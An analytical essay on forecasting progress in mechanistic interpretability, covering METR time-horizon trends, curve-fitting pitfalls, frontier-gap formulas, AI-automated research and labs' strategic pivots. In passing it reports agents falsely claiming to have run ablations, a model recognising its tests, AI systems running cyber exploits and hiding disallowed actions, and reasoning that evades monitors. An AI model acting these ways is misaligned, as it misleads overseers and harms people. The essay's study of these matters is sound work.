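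The index also can't measure most of the models that anyone has nearly explained. A network that only finds the second-largest of three numbers has no meaningful score on tests of coding or science. Pretraining loss works for small language models, and Gao and colleagues used it to match their sparse models with ordinary ones. But no fixed formula converts it into an index score. The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, while the rise in scores on a similar index had not sped up nearly as much.

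## Turning the measurements into a date

To forecast a date, someone would apply one metric and one scoring rule to comparable models in several years, fit a curve to the results, allow for the frontier moving in the meantime, and report a range. METR has done much of this for AI's ability to complete software tasks. Its series illustrates what a usable trend needs and how much can go wrong even with good data.

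### A series with one unit

The unit is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR combines the times of the successful attempts. Each AI system then attempts the same tasks, typically eight times. If a task takes a person a time $t$, METR models the system's chance of success as

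$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 such tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it remeasured 14 of its 33 earlier models, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. Interpretability researchers don't seem to have done the equivalent for the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

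For forecasting, the growth rate matters more than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error would shift the date of any given horizon by only about five months.

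The growth rate depends on which years go into the fit. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. A 32-fold increase would take 1.8 years at the 2025 rate and 2.9 years at the longer-run rate.

Model capabilities "are getting harder to measure", according to the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One difficulty is that the best models have been outgrowing the tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, none of them longer than 30 hours. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can look up online lowered the estimate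 to about 7 hours. Strangely, the estimate would also have fallen, to 9 hours, if the model had done better and passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is because unexpected failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length.

In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within two months, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too low.

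The time horizon also has problems as a unit. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Success on test tasks also may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's series with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

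The best series of this kind has a fairly stable growth rate, but its levels are uncertain and its connection to what people care about is disputed. That connection is at least as disputed for interpretability metrics, and nobody has collected enough data points to estimate their growth rate.

### Where the points run out

A forecaster who applies the first two steps to the existing metrics has very little data left. Attribution graph coverage has one published value, equivalent compute has two that aren't comparable, and the scoring rule for neurons changed along with the models. Reconstruction errors are compared across dictionary sizes instead of dates. Only the size of the largest model studied has values for many dates, and it doesn't measure understanding.

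In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used at least four or five data points for each curve before testing any predictions. No interpretability metric that measures understanding over time has even that many.

Researchers could still collect some of the missing data points, because the weights of many older open models remain available. A team could measure one model's equivalent compute with the methods of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 to see how fast the methods improve. It could also apply one unchanged method to models from each year to see how much harder or easier the models are becoming to understand.

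### The same two points under different curves

Suppose someone did publish a second value for coverage. In this invented example, attribution graphs explain 25 percent of a fixed set of prompts in 2025 and 35 percent in 2026, and the forecaster wants to know when they will explain 99 percent.

A straight line rises by 10 points a year and arrives about 7 years after the first measurement. But a percentage can't keep rising in a straight line, because it has to stop at 100. A logistic curve avoids this by rising slowly at first, fastest around 50 percent, and slowly again near the top. It assumes that the odds, the explained share divided by the unexplained share, grow by the same factor every year. The odds are 0.333 in 2025 and 0.538 in 2026, so they grow 1.62-fold. At 99 percent they have to be 99, which is 297 times the starting value, and

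$$\frac{\ln 297}{\ln 1.62} \approx 12 \text{ years}.$$

Two other curves are easy to defend. If better tools make it easier to build still better ones, coverage might grow by a fixed factor each year, at least until it gets near 100. If the prompts that remain are always the hardest ones, researchers might instead explain a fixed share of the remainder each year, here 10 points out of 75. All four curves pass through both points.

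| Curve | Years to 99% if the 2026 value is 30% | If it is 35% | If it is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage grows by a fixed factor | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Straight line | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| Logistic | 23 | 12 | 8 |
| A fixed share of the remainder each year | 63 | 30 | 19 |

The estimates in the middle column range from 4 to 30 years, and the data give no reason to prefer one row over another. Changing the second measurement by five points nearly doubles the logistic estimate, from 12 years to 23, and an error of that size would be unsurprising with 100 random prompts in each survey. If some prompts stay out of the method's reach however good the tools get, the answer in every row could be "never".

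The date also depends on the choice of 99 percent. On the logistic curve, coverage reaches 90 percent after 7 years, 99 percent after 12 and 99.9 percent after 17, so each extra nine takes almost five years. On the straight line, going from 90 to 99.9 percent takes about one year. A forecaster who uses a straight line assumes that the last prompts to be covered will be no harder than the rest, which contradicts nearly everything known about where attribution graphs fail.

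With more data, one can at least compare the curves. Epoch AI took four measures of AI capability, including METR's time horizon, and fitted eight curves to each, from the slowest-growing, a straight line, to the fastest, a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions against later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used predictions six months ahead.

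On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for all the others, with the first rising two to three times as fast. But several upward-bending curves did about as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. On the fourth measure, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI had dozens of models and predicted no more than a year ahead, while the interpretability example uses two points to predict one to three decades ahead.

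The two lines also show how new methods can make extrapolation unreliable. Nobody could have fitted the steeper line before the first reasoning models came out. Someone forecasting interpretability progress in 2026 has the same problem, because a new kind of explanation might start a steeper line, and the existing points can't show whether or when that will happen.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and misleading for tasks that it can't yet do at all. As evidence, Erdil cites a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which had no entry for answering questions, programming or mathematics. Anyone who extended the trends in that table would have missed most of what happened next.

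Under this rule, one could cautiously extrapolate how many short factual prompts interpretability researchers can trace, since they already trace some of them. One could not extrapolate to explaining a whole agent task, or to deriving a frontier model's failure rate from its weights, because nobody has done either. For such cases Erdil recommends reasoning from how hard the task must be. For example, the human brain shows that its abilities are possible with a certain amount of computation and data, which sets an upper limit on how hard they are to achieve. Complete understanding has no such limit, because no one has fully explained a network anywhere near the size of a frontier model, and so no example shows that a usable explanation exists. Erdil used the rule to argue that extrapolators are too pessimistic about AI, and they could be too pessimistic about interpretability for the same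 reason, so the rule makes the forecast less certain without making it later.

### Chasing a frontier that moves

All of the dates so far are for a fixed model. A forecast about frontier models also has to account for developers replacing them with stronger ones every few months.

Equivalent compute gives a simple way to do this. Let $F$ be the training compute of the frontier model, and $E$ its equivalent compute with the explanation inserted. The gap is $G = F/E$. For GPT-4 with its autoencoder at one layer, $E$ was 10 percent of $F$, so the gap was 10. With every layer replaced at once, a gap of 1,000 or more would not be surprising. If $F$ grows $r_f$-fold each year and $E$ grows $r_e$-fold, then after $t$ years the gap is

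$$G \left(\frac{r_f}{r_e}\right)^{t},$$

and it closes, meaning that it falls to 1, when

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r_e - \ln r_f}.$$

The growth rates have to account for better algorithms as well as more hardware, because counting operations alone would miss much of the frontier's recent progress.

The following figures are invented. They start from a gap of 1,000 and a frontier that grows fivefold a year.

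| Yearly growth in what is explained, $r_e$ | What happens to the gap each year | Years until it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Halves | 10 |
| 7-fold | Shrinks 1.4-fold | 21 |
| 6-fold | Shrinks 1.2-fold | 38 |
| 5.5-fold | Shrinks 1.1-fold | 72 |
| 5-fold | Stays at 1,000 | Never |
| 4-fold | Grows 1.25-fold | Never |

The projected date depends on the difference between two growth rates, so when the rates are close, a small error in either one changes the date a lot. The starting gap matters much less. With $r_e$ at 6, a gap of 100 closes in 25 years and a gap of 10,000 in 51. Forecasters should therefore put more effort into measuring the growth rates than today's gap, but the published figures provide only rough estimates of the gap.

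If researchers insert an autoencoder into each new frontier model and the result always performs like a model trained with 10 percent of the compute, then what they can explain is growing as fast as the frontier, and the gap stays tenfold. The gap closes only if the percentage rises from one generation to the next. Nobody has published a percentage for any frontier model after GPT-4, so it is unknown whether the percentage is rising or falling.

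In the 6-fold case, the percentage would have to rise from 0.10 to 0.12 in the first year. Researchers would have to detect that change using a measure that can vary more than tenfold depending on the assumed floor of the loss curve. Using the same floor in both years would cancel much of this error, which is another reason to fix the scoring rule in advance.

The answer also depends heavily on whether the question is about today's frontier model or the newest one at the time. With $r_e$ at 6 and a gap of 1,000, researchers would match today's frontier model in just under 4 years, because a fixed target has an $r_f$ of 1. By then the newest models would have about 500 times as much effective compute. Matching today's model could be enough for someone who wants to know how language models work in general, but it would be of little use to someone who wants to inspect each model before a company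 deploys it.

Developers could also slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's chief executive, Amodei, has called for coordination on pacing the frontier. If the frontier grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, the 38-year case would take 10 years, the same as if interpretability had sped up from sixfold to tenfold a year. The growth rates of the frontier and of interpretability have equal weight in this formula, although most forecasts treat complete understanding as a question about interpretability research.

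Reaching a gap of 1 would only meet the criterion that the replacement has the same loss as the original model. The formula also assumes that both rates stay constant for decades. The interpretability rate depends partly on how many people laboratories assign to the work, which can change quickly.

### If AI does the research

The most common reason to expect a much earlier date is that AI systems may soon do most of the research. Take the 38-year case, and suppose that after two years automated researchers raise $r_e$ from 6 to 20 while the frontier still grows fivefold. In the first two years the gap falls from 1,000 to 694. From then on it shrinks fourfold a year, and

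$$2 + \frac{\ln 694}{\ln 4} \approx 6.7,$$

so the total drops from 38 years to about 7.

There is some evidence for such a speed-up. Goodfire already uses agents to run experiments on neurons and describe them, and Cammarata wants researchers to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for automation. Many of its experiments are short programs run on models that are already available, so an agent can run a great many of them.

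Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" is the second-highest level on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. None of the work reached full autonomy. The 26 percent figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research, so the share for interpretability could be higher or lower. It is also a share of tasks, which doesn't translate directly into speed.

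*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures something closer to speed. Models worked on eight open-ended research problems, choosing the experiments and interpreting the results while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37).

For the same models on the same eight problems, the trend depends on the metric, which should worry any forecaster. The best models' advantage, measured by the computation saved, has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. When measured by final score, it has doubled every 14.6 months without accelerating. Over a year, the first trend gives 16-fold growth and the second gives 1.8-fold.

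One objection to the case for a speed-up is that agents may produce explanations faster than anyone can check them. Tan reports that some agents claimed to have run ablation studies, which involve removing a component to see what changes, but their code showed that they hadn't. Tan argues that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and that they don't yet have the tools to evaluate the evaluators. Tan's own system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases.

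Slow checking would severely limit the speed-up. Suppose people spend 40 percent of a project's time checking explanations, and agents make everything else ten times faster. The project would take 46 percent as long as before, so it would go 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't make it go more than 2.5 times as fast.

Current models seem to have weak judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another METR task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. TASTE, a benchmark described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, tests whether models can identify which proposal experienced researchers prefer in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Human researchers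 agree with the benchmark's answers only an estimated 77 percent of the time, so there is no clear standard for grading a model's judgement.

Some checks are easy to automate, such as measuring a replacement's loss or scrambling the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Agents will probably improve fastest on these scores, since training by trial and error works best where a computer can mark the answer. But there are known ways to raise these scores without improving the explanation. Causal scrubbing, for instance, tends to score vaguer explanations higher, which gives an agent working to raise the score an incentive to be vague. Automated research may therefore bring forward the date when we have a replacement with the same loss by much more than the date when we have a correct causal account.

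The other reply is that the same agents would speed up the frontier. In the 7-year calculation, automation helped interpretability and left everyone else's research unchanged. This table keeps $r_e$ at 20 from the third year on and varies the frontier's growth from the same date:

| Yearly growth of the frontier after two years | Total years until the gap closes |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7 |
| 10-fold | 11 |
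| 15-fold | 25 |
| 20-fold | Never |

If interpretability grows 20-fold instead of 6-fold, it advances about 1.7 times as fast, measured by the logarithm of what it can explain. If the frontier also advanced 1.7 times as fast, it would grow about 15-fold a year, and the total would be around 24 years. That is shorter than 38 years but much longer than 7. Most of the gain in the 7-year case came from assuming that capabilities research would not benefit.

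Newsroom America reports that a METR study in November 2026 suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The estimate is hard to assess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for interpretability. Capabilities researchers may gain more from automation because their results are easier to score. Interpretability researchers may gain more because their experiments are usually cheap, while a large training run takes weeks no matter how capable the agent that planned it. Whether automation brings complete understanding closer depends on which of these effects is larger, and a forecast that raises only one of the two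 growth rates assumes the answer.

### Reporting a range

The last step is to carry the uncertainty in the inputs through to the date. Putting a best guess for each input into the formula and adding a few years on either side gives a badly misleading range when some of the possible inputs produce no date at all.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a gap of 1,000 and a frontier that grows fivefold a year, and thinks that $r_e$ is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The gap never closes in the first two cases, and it closes in 38, 15 and 10 years in the other three. The median is 38 years, but there is no finite average because two of the times are infinite. The forecast is better summarized as a 40 percent chance that the gap closes within 15 years, a 20 percent chance that it takes about 38 years, and a 40 percent chance that it never closes at these rates. Putting the average growth rate,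 6.6, into the formula gives 25 years, which is about 10 years away from the nearest of the five cases.

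## Testing the dates and priorities that researchers have published

The published dates for interpretability don't seem to come from fitted curves. In April 2025 Amodei gave one date as a goal and another as a bet. The reference site Longterm Wiki gives a range of years. Eric Ho made a looser prediction in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025). Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, defended the most ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) but didn't predict when anyone would reach it.

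| Source | End point | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, goal | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | By 2027 |
| Amodei, bet | A reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI | In 5 to 10 years, so 2030 to 2035 |
| Longterm Wiki | Safety-critical use | In 3 to 7 years |
| Goodfire | Tools to understand, debug and edit frontier models | Before companies widely deploy superintelligent models |
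| *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* | Full understanding of how neural networks work | No date |

The only row about full understanding has no date. The others are about finding and fixing problems or putting the methods to use.

### Amodei's goal and his bet

Amodei's two end points are almost the same, but their dates are more than two years apart. He described 2027 as Anthropic's goal, and said he would "bet strongly" on the range of 5 to 10 years. A company can set a goal that it thinks it might miss, so the later range probably better reflects what he believed.

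He hoped for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to treat any problems, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment.

The essay describes some results but gives no measure of progress toward such a scan. Anthropic's researchers had extracted the 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought these were only a small fraction of the total. They had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, and expected a model to contain millions of them. In a separate exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams worked out what it was.

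The feature and circuit totals are counts of parts, and by Amodei's own estimates nearly all the parts were still missing. The exercise is much closer to what a scan would have to do. But Amodei describes only one planted flaw, and he says that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively, so it is unclear how many would have succeeded without them.

His phrase "on its current trajectory" is the closest he comes to describing a curve. He wrote that researchers could now trace a network's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it, which they couldn't do a year earlier. This was real progress, but a change from nothing to something doesn't have a growth rate that anyone could extend to 2030.

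His dates also suggest that the scan could come too late. He thought his "country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but the bet isn't due until April 2030 at the earliest. He argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to wait for interpretability to mature. If powerful AI arrived by the end of 2027, even a full two-year wait would end before April 2030.

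### How the 2027 goal stands

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins, which leaves less than four weeks, or before it ends, which leaves about 13 months. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced that it has met or dropped the goal.

Recent writing by Anthropic's researchers suggests that they haven't met the goal of reliably detecting most problems. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into finding the causes, which is useful, but it came after the damage. A scan that reliably detected most problems should have given warning of at least some of these incidents.

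Detection is also getting harder in one respect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Lindsey therefore probably doesn't think these methods already catch most problems. Anthropic says that its techniques make it "easier to detect unsafe behavior", a much more modest claim than reliable detection.

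One of the team's newer tools is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation would change if each input changed slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many tokens. Some tokens contribute mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort each layer's activations into clusters, fit a separate table to each cluster, and combine the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. The improved lens more reliably shows the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

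A tool like this might let a monitor detect a plan that the model never wrote down. But it doesn't explain how the model arrived at the plan, so it could advance Amodei's goal without changing unexplained loss, graph coverage or the share of neurons described.

Planted flaws would be a fairer test if there were enough of them. Suppose a team finds 8 of 10. A team that could find only half of all such flaws would do at least that well about one time in 18. If the team instead finds 16 of 20, the same proportion, the chance that the weaker team would do at least as well falls to about one in 170. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

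No one knows how many problems a model has beyond those planted in it, but in principle researchers could estimate the number with the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams examine the same model independently. The first finds 20 unplanted problems and the second finds 15, 10 of which the first team also found. The second team therefore found half of the first team's problems. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 15 are half of the total, so the model has about 30 unplanted problems, and the teams have found 25 of them between them. The estimate leaves out problems that neither team's tools can detect, and these may well be the worst ones.

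### A percentage with no derivation

Many people quote percentages for how much of a frontier model is understood, often without explaining where the figures came from. Longterm Wiki's summary, for instance, says that mechanistic interpretability "currently understands less than 5% of frontier model computations". The summary doesn't say what counts as one computation, which model the figure refers to, or who did the counting.

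The figure of less than 5 percent looks compatible with a wide range of estimates, including Hilton's of less than 0.01 percent of a model's inner workings. But the two would lead to very different dates as starting points. On the logistic curve from the invented coverage example, where the odds grow 1.62-fold each year, reaching 99 percent takes about 16 years from 5 percent and about 29 years from 0.01 percent.

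The site's range of 3 to 7 years also doesn't follow from the 5 percent, because the range is for safety-critical use and nobody has said what percentage that would require. According to the same summary, researchers have found more than 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure counts the whole dictionary, although most of its latents were hardly ever active. A forecaster should trace a number like this back to a measurement before using it, and leave it out if that isn't possible.

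### Why two laboratories changed course

How laboratories assign their researchers is also evidence, since insiders may know more than they publish. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced on 1 December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues said they would instead try to solve problems directly on the path to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, choosing ones that suited their skills and measuring progress with experiments. Anthropic's team described a similar shift almost exactly a year later.

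A team might drop a goal because it now seems too far off or because other work is more urgent. Only the first reason gives much evidence about when the goal will be reached.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week as the announcement, Nanda explained the change with two cases. The first concerned Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests. The model had simply become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts describing a test with those on prompts describing a real user, and the difference gave them a direction that seemed to represent being in a test. When they subtracted it, the model seemed to stop recognising that it was being tested, so they could test its behaviour again. Nanda thought this work was important, and that the long effort toward near-complete understanding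 had contributed nothing to it.

The second case was Nanda's own team's work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. In the first half of that year, the team tried to improve the scores for how well autoencoders reconstruct a model. Nanda said he didn't learn much from this, because a better score didn't show whether the technique was useful. The team then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks and found them good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods did better, such as linear probes (small classifiers trained on activations).

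In this second case, Nanda's team could improve their reconstruction metric but decided that it didn't measure what they needed to know. A forecast that extends the same metric for ten years has the same problem.

Nanda's team now starts from a long-term aim, such as making future models believe that they aren't in a test, and looks for a task on today's models that tracks it. Researchers can follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. Nanda also pointed out that today's models are capable enough to show behaviour, such as recognising tests, that nobody could study properly a year earlier, which gives a team more to do right away. He considers reverse-engineering a model so thoroughly that one could be certain it contains no deception too narrow a long-run goal. He thinks interpretability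 can help many other parts of safety work, but is "not a silver bullet".

Lindsey first argues that the work is urgent. Anthropic needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will affect later models. The worry that models reason without writing it down adds to the urgency, as does the growing number of incidents that someone has to investigate and explain to the public. These would all be good reasons to reassign people even if full understanding were only five years away.

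I would read the two announcements as weak evidence that full understanding is far off, and as much stronger evidence that these teams don't expect it in time for the problems they face now. Suppose an observer thinks a laboratory is equally likely to privately expect full understanding in 5 years or in 30. If urgent work would draw its researchers away with a probability of 50 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second, seeing them leave raises the probability of the 30-year view only to 62 percent. Without urgent work, the laboratory might abandon the goal only 10 percent of the time in the first case and still 80 percent in the second, and the same move would raise the probability to 89 percent. These numbers are invented, but the teams' stated reasons fit the scenario with urgent work better.

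### The case for continuing

In December 2025, Gao responded to the change of mood, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team. His first argument compares full understanding to using a debugger. A programmer without one adds print statements to a faulty program, learns a little from each run, and can easily misunderstand what is wrong. A debugger shows the program's actual state, and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding could do the same when behaviour alone can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming.

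He also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current systems, and that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Researchers who know why a method works are more likely to see when it is about to fail.

Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance the model loses. He says the strictest metrics that he and others can think of give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers use weaker ones and try to move to stricter ones over time.

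That is a sensible way to run a research field, but it makes progress hard to forecast. A score of zero that grows by a fixed factor stays at zero, and a logistic curve can't start at zero either. Moving to a stricter metric also breaks the series. If a method scores 80 percent on a weak test in 2025 and a better method scores 20 percent on a much harder test in 2026, a chart joining the two points would show a collapse. Gao sees a related problem with incentives, since nobody wants to publish a more rigorous result that looks no more impressive than an older one. Reporting old and new methods on both tests would at least help with the chart.

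His main evidence of progress is that circuits have become simpler. In 2022 researchers found the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and left the MLPs unexplained. OpenAI's weight-sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity.

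This is a reduction of about 250-fold in three years, or 6.3-fold a year. Extending that rate would give circuits of about one unit by the end of 2026 and a fraction of a unit after that, which is absurd. The drop came from training a new kind of model to have simple circuits, and Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder. He also notes that neurons picked at random from these models are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits.

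Gao thinks that with good metrics, researchers could build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and that by studying it they would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He doesn't say how long either step would take, and he acknowledges that full understanding might be impossible.

The clearest argument that complete mechanistic understanding is too far off comes from a commenter who said that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid this problem, because a perfect answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would change it. Good approximate arguments are also hard to make in practice, since some parts of a network take over when others fail and some work against the rest. The commenter still wanted people to pursue most of the ambitious research, because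 it may produce methods that carry over to very different AI systems.

A supporter replied that there is a limit to what pragmatic methods can achieve. If developers train a model against a signal from its activations, they reward it for hiding whatever the signal detects. Deeper understanding might let them find the cause and correct it. This commenter thought a research agenda should count as promising if it could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. That is probably the closest anyone in the discussion came to giving a date, and it assumes sustained work throughout.

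### Goodfire's optimism and its work with OpenAI

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the success of interpretability, but it gives specific reasons for optimism. Ho points out that researchers have complete access to a network, so they can read every activation and repeat any experiment. Biologists can't do this with a cell, yet biology has made enormous progress. Models also seem to contain more order than their size suggests. Goodfire recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and other researchers have found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation.

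These are good reasons to think that further work will find more structure, but they don't show how much of a model consists of such structure. A model could represent numbers as a helix and still do a vast amount of computation that has no short description. Ho grants that nobody knows how much model behaviour researchers can explain "in the limit".

Ho also argues from the history of AI. Computer vision and language processing went from academic curiosities to world-changing technologies within a few years of being scaled up, and Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world were working on interpretability full-time. A small field can grow quickly, but vision and language researchers had benchmarks that tracked what they wanted, and drawing examples from fields that succeeded leaves out the ones that didn't. Ho calls the timeline uncertain and says success isn't guaranteed.

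OpenAI has since taken a strong interest. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

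Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. In November it became one of four outside organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a programme to evaluate the alignment and safeguards of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse the insides of models to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help but thought it looked a lot like contract work.

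The price suggests that OpenAI expected interpretability to be valuable, and the breaches suggest why. A company that needs to know what went wrong in a training run will pay for a partial answer. So the deal supports Ho's prediction about debugging tools, but it is very weak evidence about whether anyone will fully explain a frontier model. It also gives Goodfire's researchers another reason to work on debugging tools rather than a full explanation.

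### What happens to a trend when the effort moves

Research progress depends on how many people work on a problem, so extrapolating any trend involves an unstated assumption about effort. In a field as small as the one Ho described, a few decisions can greatly change the amount of effort. If a team of 25 left a field of 150 full-time researchers, the field would lose a sixth of them.

The invented coverage example, in which a logistic curve reached 99 percent about 12 years after the first measurement, illustrates how losing researchers could change a projected date. Suppose that some of the researchers move to other work right after the second measurement, in 2026. If progress is proportional to effort, the yearly growth in the logarithm of the odds falls by the same share as the effort. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, losing some of them slows progress less, and progress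 might instead be proportional to the square root of effort.

| Effort that remains after 2026 | Years to 99% if progress is proportional to effort | Years to 99% if it follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 12 |
| Half | 23 | 16 |
| One third | 34 | 20 |
| None | Never | Never |

Both measurements are the same in every row, so fitting the curve more carefully would not reveal which row applies. A forecaster has to either guess how many people are still working on the problem or ask the laboratories.

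Which measurements get published also depends on where researchers put their effort. The lack of newer figures for equivalent compute and graph coverage could mean that progress stalled, but it could just as easily mean that the people who would have made the measurements were investigating security incidents. In that case, the missing figures are not evidence of how hard the problem is.

Results also affect how much effort researchers put in. Redwood Research gave up interpretability partly because of its causal scrubbing results, and Nanda's team changed direction after autoencoders did poorly on some practical tasks. Slow progress on a method can therefore lead researchers to abandon it, while a surprising success might double the number of people working on it within a year. When Amodei set the goal for 2027, he wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability". Twenty months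 later, its team was still working on interpretability, but much of the effort had moved to different questions. A forecast based on 2025 spending would have missed that change.
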